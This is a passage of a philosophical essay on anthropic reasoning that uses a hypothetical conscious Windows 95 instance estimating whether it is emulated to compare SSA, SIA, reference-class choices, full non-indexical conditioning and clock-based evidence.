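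Suppose that a conscious instance knows it is one of two types, *A* or *B*, but can't tell which. It knows that both types exist and how much people run them. Type *A* has the figures from the invented Windows 95 table, with 502 million instance-years of running time, 0.38% of it emulated. Type *B* is more like a game that people run over and over, with 5,000 million instance-years, 90% of it emulated. If *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the instance's credences in being each type, its credence in being emulated is

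*p*ₐ × 0.38% + *p*ᵦ × 90%

If the instance gives the two types equal credence, its credence in being emulated is about 45%. It could instead weight the types by running time. Type *B* accounts for 5,000 of the 5,502 million instance-years, so *p*ᵦ is 91% and the credence in being emulated rises to 82%. Pooling all the running time gives the same result, since 4,502 of the 5,502 million instance-years are emulated.

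Weighting by running time seems right in this case. Suppose Bostrom's dungeon has one wing with ten cells and another with ninety. A prisoner who can't tell which wing they are in shouldn't assign each a probability of 50%, because the larger wing has ninety of the hundred cells they might be in. For the same reason, the indifference principle gives more weight to the type with more running time.

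Equal weights also depend on how finely one divides programs into types. Microsoft, for example, released several versions of Windows 95. If *A* turned out to be three versions with the same emulated share, and the instance gave equal credence to all four types, its credence in being emulated would drop from 45% to 23%. If *B* were three versions instead, it would rise to 68%. These changes would occur even though each program's total running time stayed the same. Weighting by running time gives 82% however one divides the programs.

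The case for equal weights is better if only one of the types exists. Suppose a fair coin decided whether the world contains type *A* or type *B*, and the instance doesn't know how it landed. Under SSA, each type keeps its credence of 1/2, and the answer is 45%. Under SIA, the type with more running time gets more credence, and the answer is 82% again. (This uses observer-moments as the unit of counting.) So 45% can be a reasonable answer, but only if the instance is uncertain which programs exist and uses SSA without SIA.

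The instance can improve its estimate if it notices something that distinguishes the types. Suppose it finds that it is displaying a picture, which *A* does during all of its running time but *B* does during only 1%, because most copies of *B* run without graphics. That leaves 502 million instance-years of *A* and 50 million of *B*. If 90% of *B*'s remaining time is still emulated, the instance's credence in being emulated falls from 82% to 8.5%. A single observation about its own type can change that credence more than any of the uncertainty about sales figures or emulator speeds.

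Without such an observation, the result depends on which types the instance compares itself with. Choosing those types means choosing a reference class, even if the instance always counts across all of history and weights by running time. If a third type, *C*, has 50 billion instance-years, 1% of them emulated, an instance that can't rule out being a *C* should have a credence of only 9% in being emulated. That credence should return to 82% if the instance can rule out being a *C*.

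## Which instances belong in the reference class

The instance that couldn't rule out being a *C* knew how many instances of each type ran and how many of them were emulated. But a conscious Windows 95 in the 1990s would have had to guess how many emulated copies people would later run. The rules for locating oneself give different answers when these numbers are uncertain.

Suppose the program has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, and everything it knows about computers makes them equally likely. People run 500 native instances under both hypotheses, but they also run 4,500 emulated ones under the emulation hypothesis and none under the no-emulation hypothesis. Every instance runs for the same length of time and has the same evidence. If the program knew the emulation hypothesis was true, it would be 90% confident that it was emulated, since 4,500 of the 5,000 instances are. Its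 actual confidence that it is emulated should therefore be 90% of its credence in that hypothesis.

### Three answers to the same question

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, states SSA and SIA as formulas for that credence. For a hypothesis *H*, let *P*(*H*) be the program's credence in it before taking its own position into account. Let *m*(*H*) be the number of instances that would have exactly the program's evidence if *H* were true, and *r*(*H*) the number that would be in its reference class. The new credence is proportional to

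*P*(*H*) × *m*(*H*) / *r*(*H*) under SSA, and

*P*(*H*) × *m*(*H*) under SIA.

Since *P*(*H*) is 1/2 for both hypotheses here, only the other factors matter. The table calls them weights.

| | Weight of no emulation | Weight of emulation | Credence in the emulation hypothesis | Credence in being emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, narrowest class | 500/500 = 1 | 5,000/5,000 = 1 | 50% | 45% |
| SSA, with 5,000 other programs | 500/5,500 = 1/11 | 5,000/10,000 = 1/2 | 85% | 76% |
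| SIA | 500 | 5,000 | 91% | 82% |

The narrowest class contains only the instances with exactly the program's own evidence, so the ratio is 1 on both hypotheses and the credences don't change. The middle row adds 5,000 conscious spreadsheets, which exist on both hypotheses. They change the answer even though the program knows that it isn't a spreadsheet. A random member of the class would be a Windows 95 one time in eleven without emulation and half the time with it. Finding that it is a Windows 95 therefore gives the program a reason to believe that the emulated copies exist.

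With 50,000 spreadsheets, the credence in being emulated rises to 81%, and it approaches SIA's 82% as the number of spreadsheets grows. But this happens only because the number of spreadsheets is the same on both hypotheses. If the original 5,000 existed only in the world with emulation, perhaps because people there had more computers, the weights would be 1 and 1/2 and the credence in being emulated would fall to 30%. Widening the class to include programs that the subject knows it is not can therefore raise or lower the credence, depending on how many of them exist on each hypothesis.

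### Dividing credence among positions one can't tell apart

The last step in both rules is to apply the indifference principle within each hypothesis. The philosopher Adam Elga defended a version of this principle in 2004. In his example, Dr Evil is about to attack the Earth from a base on the Moon when he learns from a message that defenders on Earth have made an exact duplicate of him in a replica of his base and will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. The duplicate reads the same message and seems to remember the same life. According to Elga, Dr Evil should be only 50% confident that he is the original, which gives him a strong reason to surrender.

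Elga's principle applies to positions within a single world. An instance can use it to divide its credence among the 5,000 instances, assuming the emulation hypothesis is true, but not to judge how likely that hypothesis is.

Carlsmith cites the philosopher Brian Weatherson for an objection about what it means to be unable to tell two positions apart. Suppose three instances have screens of slightly different brightness. An instance can't tell the dim screen from the medium one, or the medium one from the bright one, but it can tell the dim one from the bright one. An instance with the dim screen can rule out having the bright one, so it should give that position no credence. Because the medium position is indistinguishable from the bright one, the instance should give the medium one no credence either, and by the same reasoning it should give the dim one none. The instance would then have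 no credence in any position, including its own.

Carlsmith avoids this by requiring the same evidence instead of indistinguishability. If one instance has the same evidence as a second, and the second has the same evidence as a third, all three have the same evidence. But an instance may not know exactly what its evidence is. An instance with the dim screen might wrongly include the medium one in its count. The principle is therefore harder to follow, though it no longer produces a contradiction.

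### The narrowest class

The narrowest reference class contains exactly the instances that the program might be, for all it knows. If this class worked, nobody would have to decide whether spreadsheets belong in it. But Bostrom rejects it because it prevents people from learning things that they clearly should be able to learn.

In an example from Carlsmith, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people either way. If it lands heads, one of them gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones. If it lands tails, all ten get red jackets. Someone who wakes up and sees a red jacket should presumably favour tails by ten to one. But everyone in the narrowest reference class has a red jacket whichever way the coin landed, so using that class leaves their credence in tails at 50%.

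In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom argues that the same problem would prevent us from testing theories about a very large universe. Suppose one theory implies that nearly all observers measure the same value of a physical constant as we do, and a rival implies that only a few do, because something has misled them. Our measurement ought to support the first theory. But in a large enough universe, somebody gets our value on either theory. If the reference class includes only observers with exactly our evidence, everyone in it gets our value on both theories, so the measurement supports neither.

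One could accept this result, and the forum post *Not Even Evidence* comes close to doing so. It imagines a million exact copies of you, far apart in the universe. Either none of them will ever see a pink pop-up on their screen, or all but one will see one a second from now. You see no pop-up. If your reference class includes all million copies, you should be almost certain there were no pop-ups anywhere. But the pop-ups could depend on an event so distant that no signal from it could have reached you. You would believe the same thing whether or not the event had happened, so the post concludes that you have learned nothing about it.

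A commenter replied that learning about distant things doesn't require a signal from them. If two people carry identical sealed letters to opposite ends of the universe, each can open one and know what the other says. The author answered that somebody wrote those letters before the two people separated, whereas the event in the example happens afterwards. The cases do differ in this way, but that doesn't show that the update is mistaken. If people ran this experiment many times, and pop-ups occurred in half of the runs, nearly all the copies without a pop-up would be in runs where nobody saw one. But every run contains at least one copy without a pop-up, so anyone who counted runs instead of copies would stay at 50%. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on whether one should count copies or runs.

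### The widest class

At the other extreme, the class could contain every observer, or every observer-moment. This gives the right answers about jackets and physical constants, but it makes the result depend on observers who seem irrelevant to the question.

In another of Carlsmith's cases, God creates one person in a white room and nine chimpanzees in the jungle if a fair coin lands heads, and ten people in white rooms if it lands tails. You wake up as a human in a white room. If chimpanzees belong in the class, humans are a tenth of it on heads and all of it on tails, so your credence in heads should be 1/11. If they don't, it should be 1/2. You know perfectly well that you aren't a chimpanzee. You nevertheless have to decide whether chimpanzees count as observers before you can say how a coin landed. (Under SIA, the answer is 1/11 in either case, because only the people in white rooms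 matter.)

Bostrom discusses a similar case in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. A man is in Room 1 whichever way a coin lands, and if it lands heads there is also something in Room 2. The man knows he is in Room 1. SSA gives heads a credence of 1/3 if the thing in Room 2 would be another man, and 1/2 if it would be a rock. Bostrom excludes rocks because a rock can't bet or be wrong, and because nobody could be unsure whether they were a man or a rock. He finds it harder to classify gifted chimpanzees, Neanderthals, superintelligent computers, and people who could reason about their position but aren't doing so.

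Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, doubts that there is a boundary between observers and non-observers. He asks whether a short program that prints one of its own variables is an observer, and whether two mirrors facing each other are. Vagueness in the word "observer" wouldn't matter for most purposes, but in the spreadsheet example, including 5,000 borderline cases would move the answer from 45% to 76%.

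The widest class also makes the number of later observers relevant to someone who knows they came earlier. Suppose the first instance of a program knows that it is the first, and that a fair coin will be tossed tomorrow to decide whether people run 999 more. With all of them in one class, the probability of being first is 1 if there is only one instance and 1/1,000 if there are a thousand. The first instance should then be 99.9% confident that tomorrow's toss will lead to no more instances. The Doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to the human race.

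### Classes in between

Bostrom wants a class wide enough to let us learn from measurements but narrow enough to avoid predictions about untossed coins. He proposes that different observer-moments may use different classes, and illustrates this with his coin-tossing machine, which creates one man for tails and two for heads. In this version, the first man has a black beard and the second a white one, and each spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on.

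If all the men's moments are in one class, a man who discovers that he has a black beard should lower his credence in heads to 1/3. Bostrom suggests putting the moments in the dark in one class and the moments of men who know they have black beards in another. The man's credence in heads is then 1/2 both in the dark and after he sees his beard. Bostrom defends this by arguing that the man has also lost information, since he can no longer truthfully think "this is a moment at which I don't know the colour of my beard".

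This is hard to reconcile with another of Bostrom's cases. Three people in three rooms each know the colour of their own beard. On one theory two of them have black beards, and on the other only one does. Bostrom thinks that someone with a black beard should have a credence of 2/3 in the first theory, which requires white-bearded people to be in the class. A black-bearded man who can see his beard therefore shares a class with white-bearded men here, but not in the coin case. The main difference is that the total number of people is fixed here but not in the coin case. Bostrom's theory permits grouping people differently in the two cases, but without a reason for doing so, he seems to have chosen the classes to get the answers he wants.

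Bostrom considers a principle that might determine the reference class. Thinkers could reason in whatever way they expect to lead the largest share of those who use it to the right answer. For the conscious Windows 95, the class would then contain only the copies that argue from Moore's law. But Bostrom objects that it is often unclear whether two thinkers are following the same rule, and that working out the expected share of correct answers already requires the credences the rule is supposed to provide.

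Bostrom suspects that the choice of reference class will always be partly subjective, like the choice of priors in Bayesian statistics. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, rejects the comparison because a prior expresses a belief about the world and a reference class doesn't. People with different priors disagree about how likely something is before they see the evidence, but people can disagree about whether to count chimpanzees in the reference class without disagreeing about the chimpanzees themselves. Neal sees no reason why that choice should affect what they believe about a coin.

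The insurer choosing a class for Alice faces a different problem. Tomasik points out that forecasters use a wide group only because they have too little data on the exact case. The program has no such reason to include the 5,000 spreadsheets, since it already has the number of its own instances that would exist under each hypothesis.

Neal also offers a test that rules out many classes. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and there are ten copies of Windows 95 on both. There are also ten copies of MS-DOS on theory A and a hundred on theory B. Somebody pairs each copy of Windows 95 with a different copy of MS-DOS and lets each pair talk. Every copy of Windows 95 gets a partner on either theory, so a paired copy whose reference class is copies of Windows 95 stays at 50%. Every copy of MS-DOS gets a partner on theory A, but only one in ten does on theory B, so a paired copy whose reference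 class is copies of MS-DOS favours A by ten to one. The two partners disagree even though they have the same information about the world and can discuss it for as long as they like.

If both partners put all copies of both programs in one class, they both favour theory A by 5.5 to one. SSA therefore needs a class that includes everyone a subject would expect to agree with after sharing information. This requirement counts against narrow classes, and it is hard to apply because one must first know who those others might be. Under SIA, both partners stay at 50% whatever classes they use.

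### SIA and the number of copies

SIA gives the right answer about the jackets without needing a reference class wider than the people in one's own position. If the coin lands tails, ten times as many people have red jackets, and that alone favours tails by ten to one. Neal shows that using a wider class makes no difference, as long as it includes everyone with one's evidence. SSA divides the number of matching observers by the size of the class, and SIA in Bostrom's version multiplies by that size, so the size cancels out.

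The difficulty with SIA is that it lets people conclude so much from merely existing. In Bostrom's example of the presumptuous philosopher, as Neal tells it, one theory implies that the universe contains about ten trillion intelligent species, and another implies about ten. Ordinary evidence supports both equally. A philosopher who accepts SIA is a trillion times more confident in the first theory, and would keep believing it after almost any experiment that seemed to refute it, because the chance that the experiment was faulty would be far greater than one in a trillion.

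A conscious Windows 95 could make the same mistake, if it is one. Suppose it assigns a prior probability of one in a billion to the hypothesis that somebody will run 500 trillion emulated copies. That hypothesis implies about a trillion times as many instances as the one with only 500 native copies, so under SIA the program should favour it by about a thousand to one. The program's original argument relied on Moore's law to make the copies likely, but under SIA a very small chance of a very large number of copies is enough.

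Neal thinks the philosopher's confidence is reasonable if the theories differ in how densely observers fill a universe of the same size, but that we can't draw a clear conclusion from the case if they differ in the size of the universe. Carlsmith also defends SIA and argues that we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion, though he admits he can't satisfactorily explain why existing should be evidence in this way. One explanation treats each person as a soul that God might have drawn out of a hat, with more draws in more populous worlds, but few people would believe that anyone came to exist this way. SSA has a similar problem, since nobody randomly assigned us a place in a reference class.

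### Using everything one remembers

Neal's method, full non-indexical conditioning, uses neither reference classes nor the word "I". A person using it considers everything they know and remember, then estimates how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that someone with exactly those memories would exist.

He illustrates it with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 participants, with each number equally likely at first. Each participant flips a coin three times in a separate room. You get one head followed by two tails. If you use only the fact that somebody got this sequence, the probability that there are 20 participants is 6.9%. But you also know that the person who got it had your hair colour, went to your school and shares your opinion of rice pudding. Each extra participant is another chance for the experiment to include such a person, so the probability that it includes one is very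 nearly proportional to the number of participants. The probability of 20 participants then rises to 9.5%, the same as under SIA.

In the Windows 95 example, the result depends on how much the instances differ. Suppose, contrary to the original set-up, that each has its own files and history, and that any one instance has a one in a million chance of having exactly the program's memories. An instance with those memories is then about ten times as likely to exist among 5,000 instances as among 500, and the credence in being emulated is 82%. If the chance is one in 500, the probability that such an instance exists is 63% among 500 instances and almost 100% among 5,000, and the credence falls to 55%. If all the instances are identical, at least one is certain to have the program's memories on either hypothesis, so the hypotheses remain equally likely. Dividing credence equally among the instances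 then gives 45%, the same as SSA with the narrowest class.

The method therefore has the same trouble with exact copies as the narrowest class does. If the ten people in Carlsmith's jacket case are identical except for their jackets, somebody with your memories and a red jacket exists whichever way the coin lands, so you can't learn anything from the colour. Neal responds by considering only universes so small that they probably don't contain two observers with the same memories. Tomasik finds this unconvincing and adds that the method favours a universe big enough to make your existence certain.

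The restriction is serious for programs, whatever the size of the universe. People are never exactly alike, but one command can copy a program's entire state. The search described earlier loaded saved states of Arkanoid 2.5 trillion times. If Arkanoid had memories, the search would have created an enormous number of duplicates, and Neal's assumption would have failed on a single computer.

### What counts as one instance

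Every rule that counts instances also needs a way to decide whether a machine contains one instance or several. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, describe computers that perform each calculation twice for reliability. If such a computer simulates a person, one could say that it contains two observers. Counted this way, running the emulated copies in the Windows 95 example on such machines would turn 4,500 instances into 9,000. The probability would rise from 82% to 90% under SIA, and from 45% to 47% under SSA with the narrowest class. The probabilities the program assigns to its possible situations would then depend on an engineering decision that doesn't affect anything it can experience.

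Schneider and Olum show that it would be worse to count identical simulations as a single observer. Suppose a thousand simulated people bet on a race with ten horses, a hundred on each horse, and those who bet on the same horse are identical. There are then ten observers, each with a 10% chance of winning. After the race, the operator makes a tiny change to each of the hundred winning simulations, so that they are no longer identical. This way of counting now gives a hundred winners and nine losers, so each observer who hasn't seen the result should be 92% confident of having won.

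Schneider and Olum also consider a computer that copies each state of a simulated brain from another computer instead of calculating it. Counting this as a second person seems odd. But suppose the second computer copies each state and then also calculates it, storing the result over identical data. It is hard to believe that this pointless step brings somebody into existence. They go on to magnetic tapes that merely store the states, and find no clear cutoff. So even the narrowest class has no definite list of members. Counting only machines that produce their own next state would at least exclude the tapes, but the computer that both copies and calculates would remain a difficult case.

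### Whether the members have to be observers

Counting works equally well for objects that can't think. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, replaces the people in Leslie's emerald example with green balls, three in one group and five thousand in another. If you have one of the balls and don't know where it came from, you would give the larger group the same probability as in Leslie's example, 5,000/5,003. Burock concludes that the difficulty arises whenever somebody knows the possible results of a selection but not how it was made, so it isn't specific to observers.

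Drawing balls from boxes can reproduce all three answers in the Windows 95 example. One box holds 500 white balls, and another holds 500 white and 4,500 black balls.

People who know how a ball was drawn won't disagree about the probability that it is black. If someone chooses a box at random, draws a ball and hands it to you in the dark, the probability is 45%. If they first add 5,000 green balls to each box, then choose and draw as before and tell you that the ball isn't green, it is 76%. If they instead tip the original contents of both boxes into a barrel and draw from that, it is 82%.

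Burock makes a similar point with wolves. If a forest contains either a pack of five or a pack of ten, and somebody is certain to show you a wolf, you learn nothing about the size of the pack from seeing one. If the forest contains both packs and you spot a wolf at random, it is twice as likely to belong to the larger one. In the Windows 95 example, only one of the two hypotheses is true, which resembles the forest with one pack. But nobody guaranteed that this particular instance would exist, so a defender of SIA would say the barrel is a better comparison. The instance was not picked by any draw that could settle which comparison is right.

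The arithmetic works even if the members of the class aren't observers, so a rule that excludes rocks needs some other reason. Bostrom's reason, that a rock can't be wrong about where it is, seems good if the rule is meant to make subjects right as often as possible. But it would also exclude many of the observers he wants to include, such as a program that knows which program it is and so won't mistake itself for another.

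### The view that there is no such probability

If no selection took place, perhaps the question has no answer. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) distinguishes purely self-locating credences from those that only appear to be, and argues that no way of assigning the pure ones is ever rationally compelling. The argument draws partly on Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how the chord is drawn "at random". Treating all possibilities equally only helps once someone specifies which possibilities to treat equally. The same problem arises in the invented Windows 95 table, where the emulated share is 0.38% by running time and 3.7% by starts.

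dadadarren (2020), in *Anthropic Reasoning and Perspective-Based Arguments*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It makes sense to ask how likely a randomly chosen observer is to be simulated, which is a question about the whole population from the outside. It also makes sense to reason from one's own point of view, from which it is simply given which person one is. But "the probability that I am simulated" takes "I" from the inside and the random choice from the outside, and dadadarren thinks that one can't combine them. A driver can still sensibly estimate the chance of being in the slow lane, because something actually assigned the drivers to lanes.

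A commenter, ike, replied that such probabilities describe what one expects to see. If somebody copies you overnight and labels the two of you, you can ask which label you expect to have in the morning. dadadarren answered that repeating the experiment wouldn't make the frequency settle on any value. Suppose somebody starts with one person and copies everyone every night for ten nights. Of the 1,024 people at the end, 672 would have been the original on four, five or six nights, so most people's own records would suggest a probability of about a half. dadadarren could still say that this is a fact about the group and doesn't tell you which of the 1,024 records will be yours.

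Another commenter, avturchin, asked what someone should do when a choice depends on where they are. dadadarren answered that if they care only about themselves, there is no rational choice. If they care about everyone in some group whose members will all choose the same way, there is a rational choice, but it depends on the group's numbers and not on any probability about "me". That answer is hard to accept for a prisoner in Bostrom's dungeon, who has to bet on the colour of their cell when ninety of the hundred cells are blue.

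It is more plausible for the Windows 95 example. Suppose every instance can pay *p* dollars for a ticket that pays one dollar if that instance is emulated, and all of them make the same decision. On the no-emulation hypothesis, the instances lose 500*p* dollars in total. On the emulation hypothesis, they gain 4,500 − 5,000*p* dollars. To maximize the expected total, they should buy at any price below 4,500/5,500 of a dollar, or about 82 cents. To maximize the expected average per instance, they should buy only below 45 cents. If the average also includes the 5,000 spreadsheets, the limit is about 76 cents.

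These are the same three figures the rules gave. Betting can't show which rule is right, because one first has to decide whether to care about the total or the average, and about whose average. This supports Adlam's claim that, for practical purposes, pure self-locating credences simply encode our goals. It also removes one of the most common ways of arguing for a particular credence, though it doesn't prove that there is no correct credence apart from betting.

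### When an instance knows the numbers

Most of this disagreement disappears if there is only one hypothesis. SSA and SIA differ in how they change the credences of competing hypotheses. When one hypothesis already has all the credence, both rules just divide it equally among the instances with the same evidence. If the program in the example learned that the 4,500 emulated copies existed, SSA with any class and SIA would both give 90% to its being one of them. The break-even price for the bet would also be 90 cents, because the instances would gain 4,500 − 5,000*p* dollars in total, and dividing that total by 5,000 or 10,000 doesn't change the price at which it reaches zero.

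Bostrom makes the same point with polar bears. Suppose ten of the ninety blue cells in his dungeon contain a polar bear instead of a person. A prisoner who knows this should be 80/90, or about 89%, confident that their cell is blue. If the reference class excludes bears, it contains ninety people, eighty of them in blue cells. If it includes bears, the prisoner starts with a hundred observers and rules out the ten bears, knowing they aren't one themselves, which leaves the same ninety people.

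The invented Windows 95 table fixes all the numbers, so an instance that knows the table doesn't need to choose between SSA and SIA. If it can rule out the early period, its credence in being emulated is the late period's 90%, even if its reference class includes every copy that ever runs. As with the polar bears, including native instances from the early period makes no difference once the instance knows it isn't one of them.

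## What an instance can learn from the date

An instance can rule out the early period in the invented table only if it has evidence about the date.

### Using all the evidence one has

Under the principle of total evidence, people should base their credence in a claim on everything relevant that they know. For predictions about a single case, Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, equates this with Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest reference class. In the example, a person is in a sunny area where the chance of rain is 20%, but the barometer has fallen, so the chance of rain tomorrow is 95%. The person is about to leave for the mountains and would like to keep believing the 20% figure, which is true for the area.

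A 1967 proof by the statistician I. J. Good shows what they would lose by ignoring the barometer. Suppose that taking an umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and that leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. At a 20% chance of rain, taking it is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so it's better to leave it at home. After the barometer falls, taking it is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8. If the barometer hasn't fallen, the chance of rain is 15% and leaving the umbrella at home is still better. For the overall chance of rain to be 20%, the barometer must fall on one day in sixteen. Taking the umbrella only on those days therefore gains an average of 2.8/16, or 0.175, per day, compared with 0 for never taking it and −0.2 for always taking it.

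The proof works for any payoffs. Whatever the evidence is, a person who uses it can either stay with the best fixed choice or switch to a better one, so on average they can't do worse. The proof assumes that getting the evidence takes almost no effort or money. Schurz points out that the choices can also be predictions, with accuracy scores as the payoffs.

For a conscious Windows 95, the date plays the part of the barometer. Let *q*(*t*) be the instance's credence that the date is *t*. Its credence in being of kind *k* is then

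∫ *d*ₖ(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*

If an instance knows the date, it puts all of its credence *q* on that date, and the result is the date count. If it knows nothing about the date, the indifference principle gives each date a credence proportional to the number of instances running then, so *q*(*t*) equals the weight *w*(*t*) and the result is the history count.

An instance that knows nothing about the date should give each period credence in proportion to the running time in it. Suppose the early period in the table lasts ten years and the late one twenty. The early period contains 99.8% of all the running time, so the instance should be 99.8% confident that it is in that period. Giving every calendar year the same credence would instead put two thirds on the late period and make the instance 60% confident that it was emulated, which would be a mistake.

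Partial evidence about the date gives results in between. Suppose an instance finds a music file that every late instance has but only one in a hundred early instances has, whether native or emulated. That leaves 5.01 million instance-years from the early period and 1 million from the late one. Of these 6.01 million, 0.91 million are emulated, so the instance's credence that it is emulated is 15%.

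An instance that doesn't know the table can also use the date as evidence about how many copies ran each year. Suppose 5,000 copies ran in one year and three in another, and the program knows the years were 1997 and 2017 but thinks each is equally likely to be the busy one. If it finds that it is running in 1997, it should be 5,000/5,003 confident that 1997 was the busy year. This adapts a case of Leslie's, described in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, in which someone grows three people of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex in another. A woman in the experiment who knows this, but not which sex was the larger group, should bet that it was female. If everyone bets that the larger group was of their own sex, 5,000 are right and three are wrong. SIA gives this answer, and so does SSA if the reference class includes both groups.

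### Clocks that show the wrong date

Whoever runs an emulator can set its clock to any date. An emulated copy that starts from a state saved in 1997 might also have no memory of anything after 1997.

Suppose the early period in the invented table is the 1990s, half of the late emulated instances have clocks set to the 1990s, and all other clocks are right. Then 0.45 million of the 0.9 million instance-years of late emulated use have a 1990s clock date. The first two rows below show the result. The last two use the same assumptions but raise late emulated use from 0.9 million to 9,000 million instance-years.

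| Late emulated use | Clock shows | Native | Emulated | Emulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | the 1990s | 500 | 1.45 | 0.29% |
| 0.9 | a late date | 0.1 | 0.45 | 82% |
| 9,000 | the 1990s | 500 | 4,501 | 90% |
| 9,000 | a late date | 0.1 | 4,500 | over 99.99% |

In the original case, an instance whose clock shows the 1990s can be almost sure that it is native, but it could be almost as sure before looking. The reading lowers its credence in being emulated only from 0.38% to 0.29%, because the clock also shows the 1990s during 76% of emulated running time. A late date is much stronger evidence, because the clock shows one during nearly a quarter of emulated running time but only about one part in 5,000 of native running time.

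With 9,000 million instance-years of late emulated use, an instance that hasn't looked at its clock should be 95% confident that it is emulated. If people set half of all emulated clocks back, an old date can at most double the odds of being native, from about 1:18 to 1:9, so an instance that sees a date in the 1990s should still be 90% confident that it is emulated.

An old date is therefore reassuring only if faithful re-runs, meaning emulated copies with 1990s clocks, are few compared with the originals. Re-runs make up the majority of instances with such clocks once their late running time passes 499 million instance-years. The total amount of late use doesn't matter in itself. If all 9,000 million instance-years had correct clocks, an instance that saw a 1990s date would be only 0.2% confident that it was emulated. But an instance can't tell from its own clock how many other clocks people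 have set back.

Clock errors on ordinary PCs matter too. If one early instance in a thousand wrongly showed a late date, native copies from the 1990s would contribute 0.5 million instance-years with late clocks, more than all the emulated copies do. The credence after a late reading would drop from 82% to 43%. An error rate of about one in 1,400 would lower it to 50%. This may not be a serious problem for real PCs, since a flat battery usually sets the clock back.

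The same effect becomes extreme when the numbers are larger. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, considers arguments that use the widest reference class and give odds of more than 10⁴⁰ to one against civilizations with enormous populations. At those odds, if astronomers discovered a society spread across a galaxy, we would have to conclude that they had faked the discovery, even if the chance of faked or mistaken data were only one in a billion. Lacki takes this as a reason to reject such arguments. The odds in the Windows 95 table are only about 500 to one in favour of the early period, and they come from how many copies people ran, so an instance could reasonably change its mind after checking a few more clocks.

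If the instance found more direct evidence, it could ignore the date. For example, if it noticed a timing fault that occurs in every emulator and on no PC, it would know that it was emulated, whatever its clock showed. Schurz uses this idea to defend hiring rules that ignore sex and age. Once an employer has assessed everything that directly affects how well an applicant would do the job, the applicant's sex provides no further information about their likely performance.

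### How many instances would be right

Always guessing "I am native" looks like a good rule, because that guess is right for 99.6% of the running time in the original table. Someone might still defend the history count on that basis.

But it is right for only 18% of the running time in which the clock shows a late date. Suppose instead that each instance answers "native" if its clock shows the 1990s and "emulated" if it shows a late date. This rule is right for 99.7% of all running time and 82% of the running time with a late date. The two rules differ little in overall accuracy because only 0.55 million of the 502 million instance-years have late clocks. Even a rule that was always wrong for those instances could be right 99.9% of the time overall. An instance with a late clock should therefore judge a rule by its accuracy among instances with late clocks.

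When late emulated use is 9,000 million instance-years, reading the clock doesn't change the number of right answers. The best fixed answer is "emulated", which is right for 95% of the running time, and it remains the better answer whichever date the clock shows. This is consistent with Good's proof, because evidence that doesn't change anybody's choice leaves the result unchanged.

Bostrom gives a different reason why it isn't enough to count how many people would be right. In the dungeon with ninety blue cells and ten red ones, all hundred prisoners would win if they followed a list with the correct bet for each name, such as red for Harry Smith and blue for Geraldine Truman. But there are many such lists, most of them are bad, and the prisoners can't tell which one is right. An instance that reads its clock doesn't have this problem, because it knows from the table what a late date implies.

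Counting right answers also can't distinguish a good credence from an overconfident one. Ninety prisoners win their bets whether they are all 90% confident of being in a blue cell or all certain of it. Bostrom objects that prisoners who were certain would accept a bet on blue at any odds, so as a group they could lose any amount of money. They also couldn't learn from experience, because a prisoner who gave red a probability of zero couldn't raise it by Bayes' rule, even after stepping out and seeing that the cell was red.

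A penalty for inaccurate credences avoids this problem. Suppose each instance loses the square of the difference between its credence in being emulated and the truth, which is 1 if it is emulated and 0 if it isn't. If a share *s* of the instances with a given clock reading are emulated and all of them have credence *p*, the average loss is

*s*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *s*)*p*²

The average loss is smallest when an instance's credence that it is emulated, *p*, equals the share of instances that are emulated, *s*. For the instances with late clocks, *s* is 82%. Their average loss is 0.15 if their credence is 82%, 0.18 if they are certain that they are emulated, and 0.81 if they keep the 0.38% from the history count.

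### Typical observers in a very large universe

These arguments matter in practice to cosmologists because, if the universe is big enough to contain many people with exactly our memories and measurements, a theory of the whole universe doesn't tell us which of them we are. In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) propose that an observer should make predictions as if chosen at random from everyone in the same subjective state. An observer's subjective state is everything she believes at one instant about herself and her surroundings, whether or not it is true. A copy in the 1990s and a later copy with the same memories and a clock set back would be in the same subjective state, so the proposal gives the same 0.29% and 82% in the clock example.

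They choose such a narrow class partly to avoid deciding whether Neanderthals belong in it, and partly to use all the information an observer has. An example they take from Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin shows how much that information can matter. In it, a universe contains equal numbers of large and small civilizations, each with exactly one astronomer, and nobody knows how big their own civilization is. An astronomer should give a credence of 1/2 to living in a large civilization, since half of all astronomers do, while an ordinary citizen should give more than 1/2, since most citizens do.

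Azhar and colleagues support their principle with an argument about how many observers would be right. In an example of Vilenkin's, everyone at a conference wears a hat they can't see, and 80% of the hats are white. If they all bet that their own hat is white, 80% win. If they bet at random, about half do. Azhar and colleagues then imagine many observers measuring the same quantity with a standard error of 1%. Some assume that they are typical. The others assume that observers like them should expect readings 10% above the value their theory gives, and correct for it. In the first group, 95% of observers have a best estimate within 2% of the truth, compared with about 3 in 10¹⁵ in the second.

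This comparison is too easy to win because the only rival is a bias ten times as large as the measurement error. Observers who thought their instruments were twice as precise as they are would make the same best estimates as typical observers and do equally well, despite being overconfident. The paper adds that one could reach similar conclusions about assumptions that change the spread of the results, but only with a different measure of success, such as the squared loss above.

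For Windows 95, "always say native" is right for 99.6% of all instances but only 18% of those with late clocks, so the answer depends on which group is counted. The paper avoids this bad rule because it has already restricted the group to observers in the same subjective state. Those observers can then use the argument from how many would be right to decide what to predict, but the argument doesn't show that theirs is the right group to count.

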